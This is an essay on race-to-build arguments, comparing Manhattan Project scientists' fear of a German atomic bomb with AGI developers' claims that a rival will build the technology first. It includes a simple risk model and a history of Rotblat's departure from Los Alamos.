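# Race-to-build rationales from the Manhattan Project to frontier AGI developers

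## The argument that a rival will build it first

A race-to-build rationale is the argument that one should build a dangerous technology because a worse actor would otherwise build it first. Many physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs, reasoned this way about Germany, and the heads of several AI companies reason this way today. Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made this argument briefly in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, which Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints from a later lawsuit's file. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk thought the idea was probably worth a conversation,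 and both men were among OpenAI's founders that December.

### What the argument assumes

Four premises carry the argument:

- People can build the technology within a few years (the imminence belief).
- A particular rival is trying to build it and could get there first (the rivalry belief).
- The rival's success would be worse than one's own.
- Joining the race does not add more danger than it removes.

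In AI, the technology at issue is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is a further step, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. People who agree about what today's models do can still differ by years over when AGI will arrive, partly because they define it differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as at least matching the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a much lower bar, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

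A rival government's budgets, staff and supplies of uranium or computer chips are better evidence of whether it has a programme to build the technology than its character is. A government can be as bad as its enemies fear and still have no such programme.

Altman gave no reason in the email for thinking Google would be worse. A rival can be worse because it is careless and so more likely to lose control of what it builds, or because it is malign and so more likely to use it for conquest. The difference matters because a builder can publish its safety methods and hope that a careless rival adopts them, but better control of its machines may only make a malign rival more dangerous.

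In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the case for a national race and split this premise into two claims. The first is that whoever controls AGI while competitors do not would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for world domination. The second is that a nation's safety would then depend on who held that advantage. They doubt the first claim because a competitor one step behind may still be able to defend itself, and because AI companies in 2025 could not keep well-resourced states from stealing their models.

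Many of their objections concern the last premise, about added danger, because a race leaves less time for safety research and for laws and treaties, which are slow to develop. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, states have a reason to race for it, but a state that sees itself losing also has a strong reason to fight before the other side finishes.

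In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He also holds that a careful company can lead its competitors to adopt safer practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits, and that the total risk is therefore smaller than it would be without the company. He concedes that a company has more of this influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

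### When a sprint lowers the risk

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the belief that a rival is racing to build the technology. Suppose a builder cares only about the chance of catastrophe and must choose between abstaining and a sprint, a crash programme that puts speed ahead of cost and caution. The Manhattan Project was such a sprint. The essay *Are you really in a race?* puts its peak-year funding at 0.4% of American GDP and the equivalent for AGI at about $84 billion a year.

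Let r_us be the chance of catastrophe if the builder sprints, r_rival the chance if the builder abstains and the rival builds, and r_none the chance if neither does. Let q be the chance that the rival builds the technology if the builder does not. Sprinting lowers the risk of catastrophe only if

r_us < q × r_rival + (1 − q) × r_none

As long as r_rival is larger than r_none, the condition amounts to a threshold for q:

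q > (r_us − r_none) / (r_rival − r_none)

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate of any real project, that r_us is 10%, r_rival is 20% and r_none is 2%. The threshold is then 8/18, or about 44%. A builder who puts q at 80% faces a 16.4% risk from abstaining and 10% from sprinting, so sprinting is less risky. If better intelligence then lowers q to 10%, the risk from abstaining falls to 3.8%, and the same builder should stop, even though their values and their opinion of the rival haven't changed.

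*Are you really in a race?* describes a future in which well-meaning people perceive an "AGI gap" because an opponent has more than a 10% chance of building AGI first, and so they support a sprint. On these numbers, a 10% chance is far too low to justify a sprint.

At the other extreme, in some statements of the rationale, q is at or near 100%. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, calls the company's position "a calculated bet", on the grounds that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. When q is 100%, the formula reduces to r_us < r_rival, so a builder whose own project carried a 19% risk could go ahead against a rival at 20%. The argument depends mostly on whether powerful AI is in fact coming regardless, which is a question of fact about other people's programmes.

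Whether a rival will build the technology also depends on how it responds to the builder. In the formula, q is the chance that the rival builds if the builder abstains, and nobody can infer that from what the rival does while the builder is sprinting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an actor who holds back makes its opponents substantially less likely to race, because racing persuades them that they must race too. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of building the technology if it sees a sprint and a 35% chance if it doesn't. Then q is 35%, the risk of abstaining is 8.3%, and the sprint was a mistake even though the builder was right that its competitor was determined.

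Modest changes to the other assumptions move the threshold a long way.

| Assumption | Risk of sprinting | Risk of abstaining at q = 80% | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10% | 16.4% | 44% |
| Haste raises the builder's own risk to 15% | 15% | 16.4% | 72% |
| The builder has only a 70% chance of winning, and a rival hurried by the sprint carries a 25% risk | 14.5% | 16.4% | 69% |
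| The rival is more careful than feared, at 12% | 10% | 10% | 80% |

The benefit Amodei expects from Anthropic's example would lower r_us, because r_us covers everything that happens in a world where the builder takes part.

The formula also treats every catastrophe as equally bad, which few people believe. Suppose that 12 of the 20 percentage points in r_rival represent life under the rival's rule and the other 8 represent extinction, and that the builder considers the rival's rule half as bad as extinction. Then r_rival counts as 14%, and the threshold rises to 67%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise expect this consideration to count against racing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches the opposite result for some cases, because a state that races may also lose, and if defeat is milder than destruction, racing looks less terrible,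 particularly when the risk of an AI disaster is low. Whether the consideration counts against racing depends on whether defeat is mainly a danger for those who abstain or also for those who race and come second.

### Three explanations of haste

The second row of the table brings in safety. Corner-cutting means dropping, shortening or weakening a safety measure that the builders themselves had thought necessary. A race model in *To regulate or not* (2019) shows why this is attractive. Developers who follow safety procedures spend resources on them and advance at normal speed, while those who ignore the procedures save those resources and move faster. For someone who joined a race to be the careful one, every cut reduces the margin that justified joining. In the example, once r_us reaches 20%, no value of q makes the sprint worthwhile. Builders who know this may still cut corners, and there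 are three common explanations for why.

The simplest explanation is that builders believe what they say, that the technology is near and a rival is close. If so, they should cut more corners as those beliefs strengthen, whatever their ethics or salary, and cut the most in a tight contest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states and find that the temptation to cut corners peaks when neither is ahead, whereas a state with a clear lead can sometimes pause. Builders who are motivated by a belief in a rival should also want to know whether that belief is true. When it weakens, they should restore the tests they had skipped, slow down or leave, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944.

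Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people take risks in response to a competitor. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half and gave a larger immediate payoff. Each player's unsafe choices raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

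The two researchers preregistered a comparison between the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured separately, did not predict their choices either, but the opponent's last move did. In the fullest analysis, of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the odds of an unsafe choice were a little under twice as high after the opponent had played unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made unsafe play less likely, but the result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move, and all these patterns came from exploratory work after the registered hypotheses had failed. Also, only the player who acted recklessly suffered the setback, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Participants hurried even though they had no reason to think that an opponent's victory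 would be bad for the world, so a response to a competitor's moves is weak evidence for a race-to-build rationale in particular.

Another proposed explanation for haste is longtermism, the ethical view that improving the far future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually give great weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future. If longtermism causes haste, longtermists would cut more corners than colleagues who aren't longtermists but hold the same beliefs about the technology and the rival. They would also accept harm to workers or customers before weakening a safeguard against extinction.

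But longtermism can just as easily favour delay. A longtermist should find a sprint with a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future appalling, since waiting a few years loses little compared with a future that might last millions of years. Once the rival is no longer a threat, a longtermist should be among the first to stop. Longtermism therefore recommends hurrying only when combined with a belief that a rival might win. According to *Are you really in a race?*, people who took AI risk seriously when few others did might join a sprint because they had come to believe, wrongly, that an unsafe opponent was about to win.

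The last account explains haste by money, status, curiosity and loyalty to a team, which make people hurry in every industry, rather than by fear or philosophy. If it is right, corner-cutting should occur where there is a prize to win, among people of every ethical outlook, and the disappearance of a dangerous rival should change little while the prize remains. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the AI contest as a race by a handful of companies "to win market share and attract investor cash". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly agrees, writing that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. In September 2017 two of OpenAI's founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk and Altman that they had let the idea of financial return two or three years off "drive our decisions", and that this was why they had not pressed their worries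 about who would control AGI. Their admission concerns a negotiation over the company's structure, so it is not evidence that anyone skipped a safety test.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the risk from racing comes from competition for the commercial prize. In the model, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each gains by arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. They take 18 months when racing. A common rule on research spending would extend that to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of this difference in risk to competition for the prize, or 44% assuming a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed.

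These shares are weaker evidence about motives than they seem. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the companies in the model would devote half their computing power to research. Gan therefore attributes to the prize all the speed that impatience and shared danger don't explain. If executives also hurry because they think a competitor is reckless, the effect of that motive is counted as part of the prize's effect.

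More than one of these explanations can apply to the same project, or even the same person. Altman's 2015 email made an argument about Google and also proposed "startup-like compensation" for the staff if the project worked. A programme may start from fear of a rival and continue because people's salaries and careers depend on it. A longtermist may join because of the risk of extinction and hurry because of the rival. Behaviour during a close race will rarely show which of these motives people have, since all of them favour speed.

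Fear of a bad outcome and desire for the prize are easier to tell apart when they would lead builders to react differently to news about a rival. If the leading competitor turns out to be careful and well-meaning, a builder who fears a bad outcome should be relieved, while one who wants the prize should be as anxious as before. If the feared programme turns out not to exist, only the first builder loses the reason to hurry. Builders sometimes name a new rival at that point, and it then matters whether they had evidence about that rival before they needed a new reason to hurry.

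## The race against Germany and its end, 1939–1945

The physicists who urged Britain and the United States to build an atomic bomb had good reasons to fear a German one. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei with neutrons, in Berlin in December 1938. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics, stayed in Germany when many of his colleagues fled. Germany also controlled Czechoslovakia's uranium mines, and in 1940 its army took about 1,200 tons of uranium ore from Belgium. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), many people believed Germany might be two years ahead.

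### The case for an Allied bomb

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin in 1933, first tried to keep the research secret. In the spring of 1939 he and a few others asked colleagues to stop publishing on chain reactions, in which the neutrons from each fission cause further fissions. Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes this as a concerted attempt to restrict the knowledge. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris published its measurements anyway, and Szilard turned to the American government.

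On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to draft. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. His evidence about Germany was thin. The country had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines, and the son of a senior German official worked at the Berlin institute where physicists were repeating American experiments. Einstein wanted the government only to stay in touch with the physicists, secure uranium ore and help pay for experiments. In 1947 he told *Newsweek* that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

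In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of pure uranium-235, the uranium isotope that fissions most readily, would be enough for a bomb. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Their estimate of the amount needed was far too low, but British officials concluded from it that a bomb was practicable.

Frisch and Peierls said in their memorandum that they had no information about a German project, but thought it quite conceivable that Germany was developing the weapon because all the theoretical data were public. They argued that no shelter could protect a large population, so the best reply was to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb. Britain should therefore start production quickly, even if it never meant to attack with the bomb. To check whether the fear was justified, they suggested watching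 Germany's uranium purchases and the movements of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented the best method of separating isotopes.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, arrived in Liverpool in April 1939 to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, recorded in 1998, he said the idea of a bomb had come to him that February and he had tried to push it out of his mind. In August he took his calculations to his former teacher in Warsaw, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no mistake in them. Wertenstein said he would never do such work himself, but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Germany then overran Poland within weeks. Rotblat wrote that this finally overcame his scruples, in a passage reprinted in Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*. In November he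 proposed experiments to Chadwick, who gave him two assistants. By 1941, he later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH, they and others had established that a bomb was scientifically feasible.

Rotblat wanted the bomb only as a deterrent. *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005) quotes his later explanation that he never envisaged using it, even against Germany. His version of the race-to-build rationale was therefore narrower than most, because a deterrent would have no purpose if Germany had no bomb. Rotblat also came to doubt that deterrence would have worked. He thought it very likely that Hitler, if he had a bomb, would have ordered the destruction of London from his bunker whatever the retaliation.

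### What Germany decided in 1942

The German nuclear programme started early, as the physicist Jeremy Bernstein recounts in The New York Review of Books. By the end of April 1939 German scientists had told the army that uranium might make a new kind of explosive, and by August the army had a research programme. About a hundred scientists eventually took part, including Heisenberg and Hahn. They assumed that the Allies were working on nuclear energy too, but until 1941 they expected Germany to win the war before it could matter.

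At a meeting in Berlin in February 1942, Heisenberg told German officials that enough uranium-235 would produce an explosion of "utterly unimaginable effect". Clusius, the chemist whom Frisch and Peierls had suggested watching, spoke there on enriching uranium. But the army handed control of the project to a civilian research council that year. Albert Speer, the new armaments minister, did not expect nuclear energy to affect the war, though he encouraged the scientists to continue because of its long-term uses.

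Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, attributes Germany's decision not to sprint for a bomb to the effort and time required in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). The Germans concluded that a bomb would take an immense effort they could hardly spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. They believed they had a rival but saw no reason to sprint because they didn't think a bomb was imminent.

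Germany was left with a small, divided research effort. In 1940 Walther Bothe had wrongly concluded that graphite was useless for slowing neutrons in a reactor, because his sample contained impurities. The Germans then depended on heavy water, which is rare, and most of it came from one Norwegian company whose works the Allies bombed and sabotaged. Heisenberg insisted on a poor reactor design and took most of the uranium from a group with a better one. The Germans never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago did on 2 December 1942. The Manhattan Project went on to employ about 130,000 people at its peak.

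Historians have long disputed whether the German physicists held back on purpose. Heisenberg later suggested they had moral reasons, while General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, thought they had misunderstood the physics. *War on Heisenberg*, a review in the London Review of Books, accepts that they wanted to build a reactor and not a bomb, and adds that Heisenberg apparently thought a bomb impracticable.

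The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured scientists in 1945. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that the bomb contained uranium, and Hahn said he had thought such a weapon was twenty years away. Kurt Diebner, an administrator of the project, said they had always expected to need two years for one bomb. Heisenberg's disbelief is easier to explain if he had thought a wartime bomb impossible than if he had deliberately withheld one. On either account, Germany had no programme to produce a bomb after 1942, so his motive hardly mattered for the Allies.

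### What the Allies knew, and when

American fear of a German bomb peaked in the middle of 1942, just as Germany was giving the work a lower priority. On 22 June Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. Wellerstein notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. Compton correctly assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own, but wrongly inferred that they would reach the same decision. Wellerstein considers the fear genuine but also self-serving, since it helped Compton argue for a faster American programme.

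Evidence from Europe began to arrive the following year.

| Date | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence can easily account for Heisenberg's movements and finds no sign of industrial work on the necessary scale | The German programme is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | Groves reviews the British findings | A German weapon is unlikely, but he cannot rule it out |
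| February 1944 | War Secretary Henry Stimson briefs members of Congress | The United States is "probably in a race" |
| June 1944 | Stimson briefs some of them again | There had been a serious race "in the early part of this effort" |
| Summer 1944 | Joliot-Curie talks to Allied officers in Paris | The Germans have made little progress |
| Late November 1944 | American investigators study captured papers in Strasbourg | Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to have one soon |
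| Spring 1945 | Allied troops capture the laboratories, the ore and the leading scientists | No doubt remains |

Britain had better sources in Germany than the United States did, including Paul Rosbaud, a chemist who worked for a scientific publisher there. Groves did not trust the British conclusion enough to act on it. In a memo of 17 January 1944 to Field Marshal John Dill, the senior British officer in Washington, he called the evidence "indirect and negative". Germany had enough uranium, and its scientists had taken an early interest in the problem. Groves would not disregard the danger until someone explained both facts away.

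In the sprint formula's terms, Groves was willing to continue even if q, the chance of a German bomb, was barely above zero. His position was consistent if he thought an American bomb added no danger of its own, because r_us then equals r_none and the threshold falls to zero. Anyone who thought an American bomb would be dangerous in itself needed stronger evidence of a German one to justify continuing. The lack of such evidence was also more informative than Groves allowed, since the American project had needed enormous factories. Wellerstein remarks, in reply to a reader, that believing in a German bomb eventually meant imagining the Germans "performing miracles".

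Groves had set up a unit called Alsos to follow the Allied armies and look for German nuclear work. Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist, led its scientific team, which inspected laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had held a university post, and found papers that showed no large-scale bomb project. Goudsmit concluded that Germany "had no atom bomb and was not likely to have one", but he wanted further investigation before he would be sure.

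Historians disagree about when this convinced Groves. His biographer, Robert S. Norris, dates it to the end of November or the beginning of December 1944 in a comment on *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein 2012). Wellerstein, in a later article, dates it to the spring of 1945. An April 1945 memo from Groves to General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, supports the later date. Groves's staff had just found most of the Belgian ore in Germany, and he wrote that its capture "would seem to remove definitely" any chance of a German atomic bomb in the war.

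Groves saw nearly all of this evidence, and according to Norris he tried to limit who else learned of it so that the scientists would keep working. Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, heard about British intelligence reports. While visiting Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, he asked Rotblat to calculate whether Germany could poison London with radioactive material. Rotblat found that Germany could not make nearly enough.

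Most scientists at Los Alamos saw no such reports. The historian Martin Sherwin, interviewing Rotblat in 1989, said that Los Alamos did not hear about the Alsos findings until much later (*Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). The physicist Philip Morrison had told him that quite late in the war Morrison was still trying to work out what German shipments of supplies might mean. Even so, anyone at Los Alamos could compare the size of the American effort with the state of the German economy. Wellerstein judges that by the end of 1944 the scientists there seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target.

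### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Rotblat made that comparison soon after he arrived in early 1944. The bomb was still far off even though the Americans had almost unlimited resources, and Germany was losing the war. He said in 1998 that he kept working because he couldn't be sure the Germans had not found a shortcut.

At first Rotblat lived with Chadwick and his family, and Groves sometimes came to dinner. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project", Rotblat recalled that one evening in March 1944 Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, who had helped Hitler invade Poland. But thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany, and he felt that Groves was betraying an ally and was too stunned to answer him.

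Rotblat also talked often with Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, who came to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news. Bohr foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat said in 1989 that he had never thought in such terms before. Bohr's prediction gave him a reason to regard even a successful American bomb as dangerous.

Late in 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Within days, Rotblat asked to leave. Chadwick disagreed with Rotblat's reasons and warned that the request would cause unpleasantness with the Americans, but he passed it on to Captain Peer de Silva, the security chief at Los Alamos.

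De Silva showed Chadwick a thick dossier that portrayed Rotblat as a spy. According to the agents who had followed him for months, Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland, parachute in and hand over the secrets of the bomb. They alleged that his contact was a young woman in Santa Fe. Rotblat had in fact visited her, with Chadwick's permission, to help her through a personal crisis, and the visits broke a security rule. But the agents had given dates for the incriminating conversations, and Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere on those dates. De Silva conceded that the dossier was worthless.

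He still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Bernstein, who exchanged emails with Rotblat, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2005 that officials threatened to arrest Rotblat if he did. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a partly true cover story, that Rotblat was worried about his wife, Tola, whom he had left in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party without learning his main reason for leaving, so his departure could not prompt them to reconsider their own positions.

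Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Chadwick had helped him put a box of research notes and letters on the train from Washington to New York, but it was missing when he arrived, and nobody ever found it. The following year he learned that the Nazis had murdered his wife.

### Doubts about his account

Rotblat published this story forty years after the event. Martin Underwood reported in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) that papers in Rotblat's archive are inconsistent with some aspects of his account of Los Alamos, and considered how the inconsistencies could have arisen.

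Rotblat's dates differ from those in other sources. He told Sherwin that he reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but Groves's appointment book places him in Washington on 25 February. He was also certain that Chadwick brought the news about Germany in October, but the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* dates it to November. Bernstein presumed that the news came from the Strasbourg papers, which would rule out October. But Chadwick did not need those papers, because British intelligence had reached the same conclusion a year earlier.

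His versions of Groves's remark have a more important difference. In the 1985 version Groves called the Soviets "the real purpose" of the bomb, in the 1986 version "the whole purpose", and in the 1989 version only "one purpose". The 1989 version would have surprised few people, since a general might be expected to plan for the next war while fighting the present one. Wellerstein finds the story plausible but almost "too perfect". Groves later gave it some support when he testified at the 1954 hearing on the security clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. Groves said that within about two weeks of taking charge of the project, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis.

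Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer, disputes both the details of Rotblat's departure and the motive for it. As Wellerstein summarises his argument, Groves and Chadwick partly pushed Rotblat out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves had made an exception to let him join. On Brown's account, a quarrel then broke out over French scientists on the project who wanted to return to Paris and see Joliot-Curie, by then a known Communist. Chadwick could simplify matters with the Americans by removing everyone who wasn't British from his team.

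The French dispute explains why Rotblat was allowed to leave more convincingly than why he asked to, since Wellerstein dates it to December 1944, after Rotblat's request in every version of the story. Chadwick had another reason to agree. Brown (2025), in *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, quotes a letter in which Chadwick saw "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in having Rotblat back in Liverpool. Brown calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" but no less noble. For several years after leaving, Rotblat taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join Britain's own atomic programme.

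The central claim, that Rotblat left because of what he believed about Germany, holds up fairly well. He heard Groves's remark in March and stayed for about eight more months, then left soon after hearing that there was no German bomb. He told Bernstein that the remark had shocked him but that the news about Germany made him leave.

### Why the others stayed

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason as he had, and he was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. A few others, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, had refused to take part at all, as Patrick Marnham notes in *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Brown's biography. Rotblat later listed the reasons that people gave him for staying:

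- The most common was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and thought that the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test.
- Some believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
- Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone.
- The majority, in his view, had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

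This list is one man's impression, based on conversations he had before he announced his departure and long afterwards, since he could not discuss the question in between. The last item is also his judgement of people who may not have told him what they thought.

Two of those who stayed later said they had not thought about whether to continue. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist in the theoretical division, said in a 1981 BBC interview that he had joined because of the German danger, but that it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany was defeated. He called this failure immoral. Robert Wilson, who led the group in which Rotblat had worked, said in the documentary *The Day After Trinity* that he would like to think he had considered leaving when Germany fell. Given everything he believed, he could not understand why he hadn't, except that nobody around him was thinking of it.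 *The Physicist Who Quit Los Alamos, on Principle* contrasts Wilson, who had qualms but remained to the end, with Rotblat.

Wilson organised a meeting at Los Alamos on what the bomb would mean for civilisation. He recalled that Oppenheimer persuaded those present to finish the bomb so that the nations founding the United Nations would know such a weapon existed. Oppenheimer's argument concerned the future of the world, and was a reason to complete the bomb even after the German danger had gone.

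Many of the scientists did not know in the winter of 1944–45 what Alsos had found, so secrecy explains some of their behaviour that winter, but not what they did after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. If fear of a German bomb had still been their main motive, they should have slowed down. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they had never worked harder to speed things up than between the German surrender and the bomb's use. After the surrender they were working towards a July test while the war against Japan continued.

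Rotblat wrote in 1985 that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not promise to act differently in the same circumstances. A historian of the Pugwash Conferences, the disarmament meetings Rotblat helped found, suggests in *Rotblat* (2009) that this was mostly a scientist's exactness with words. But Rotblat's next sentence, which says that moral ideas seem to "get thrown overboard once military action starts", points to a more serious meaning.

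Rotblat gave an example from the project. On 25 May 1943 Oppenheimer wrote to Fermi about poisoning food with radioactive strontium, a method that American officials feared Germany might use. Oppenheimer advised against attempting it unless they could kill half a million people. The project seems to have dropped the idea, which Rotblat presumed was only for technical reasons. Fear that Germany might use the method had led Oppenheimer to consider using it first.

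### Japan and the Soviet Union

Planners had begun to consider Japan as a target well before the German threat disappeared. In May 1943 the committee that supervised the project discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, an island base in the Pacific. One reason was that if the bomb failed to explode, the Japanese would learn less from it than the Germans would. In June Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, told Roosevelt that the project's emphasis would change if the intended target were Japan instead of Germany. In September 1944, two months before the Strasbourg discovery, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb on Japan "after mature consideration".

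Wellerstein describes this as a gradual change in the bomb's purpose, from a deterrent to a weapon for attacking a country that had no atomic bomb. The change removed the race from the rationale, because the argument for using the bomb on Japan was that it would end the war sooner, whether or not any other country was trying to build one.

The Soviet Union could take Germany's place as the rival. The Alsos mission had been set up to find out whether Germany had a bomb. When its teams entered Germany in February 1945, they had orders to keep German nuclear materials and scientists out of Soviet hands, in order to delay a Soviet bomb. One important uranium plant, at Oranienburg north of Berlin, lay in the planned Soviet zone, and American troops could not get there before the Soviets. Groves asked Marshall to have it destroyed, and 612 American bombers dropped nearly 2,000 tons of explosives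 on it on 15 March.

Some scientists at the Chicago laboratory, where the urgent work was largely over, argued that these new purposes needed a new justification. James Franck, a refugee physicist and Nobel laureate, chaired a committee that included Szilard and the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch, who wrote most of its report. The committee submitted the report to Stimson in June 1945. It expected the American lead to be short, perhaps three or four years, and thought only an international agreement to control the weapon would give lasting protection.

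The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement depended on and would start an arms race. It asked the government to demonstrate the bomb first on a desert or a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then rejected an ultimatum, the United States might consider using the bomb, with the approval of the United Nations and the American public. The committee also anticipated the objection that taxpayers would want a return on the money already spent. That month, a panel of four senior scientists (Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence) reported that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

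Szilard had done as much as anyone to start the project, and in July he circulated a petition to President Truman. Seventy scientists signed the version dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, whose only defence might have been to reply in kind, but that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh the moral responsibility of being the first to use it. They warned that a country that set this precedent might open an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale.

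Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and Groves did not pass it to Stimson's office until 1 August. Truman never saw it. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

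## Safety decisions in the Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

Manhattan Project staff cut corners on safety, and several of the worst cases came after Germany's defeat. Longtermism as a doctrine cannot have been the reason, because philosophers did not name it until the 2010s. Project staff took more care over a danger that a longtermist would put first, the chance that a single explosion might kill everyone.

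### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. One of them, Edward Teller, wanted to use a fission explosion to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. He asked whether the same heat might make the nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to cause others, the reaction could spread around the world. Oppenheimer went to tell Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found ignition of the air "incredibly unlikely", as he told the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

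A nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere only if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost it. Nitrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse readily only at enormous temperatures. At those temperatures, electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent, so the radiation escapes and the gas cools. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air to about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star, where similar reactions take millions of years. A star stays hot because its radiation can hardly escape, whereas a bomb heats only a small volume.

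Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller gave a fuller analysis in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. Wherever they were unsure, they exaggerated the danger. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided fast enough. Even so, they calculated that the air would always lose more energy than it gained. The ratio of loss to gain fell as the temperature rose, to only about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature, and the first atomic bomb was about a hundred million times too weak.

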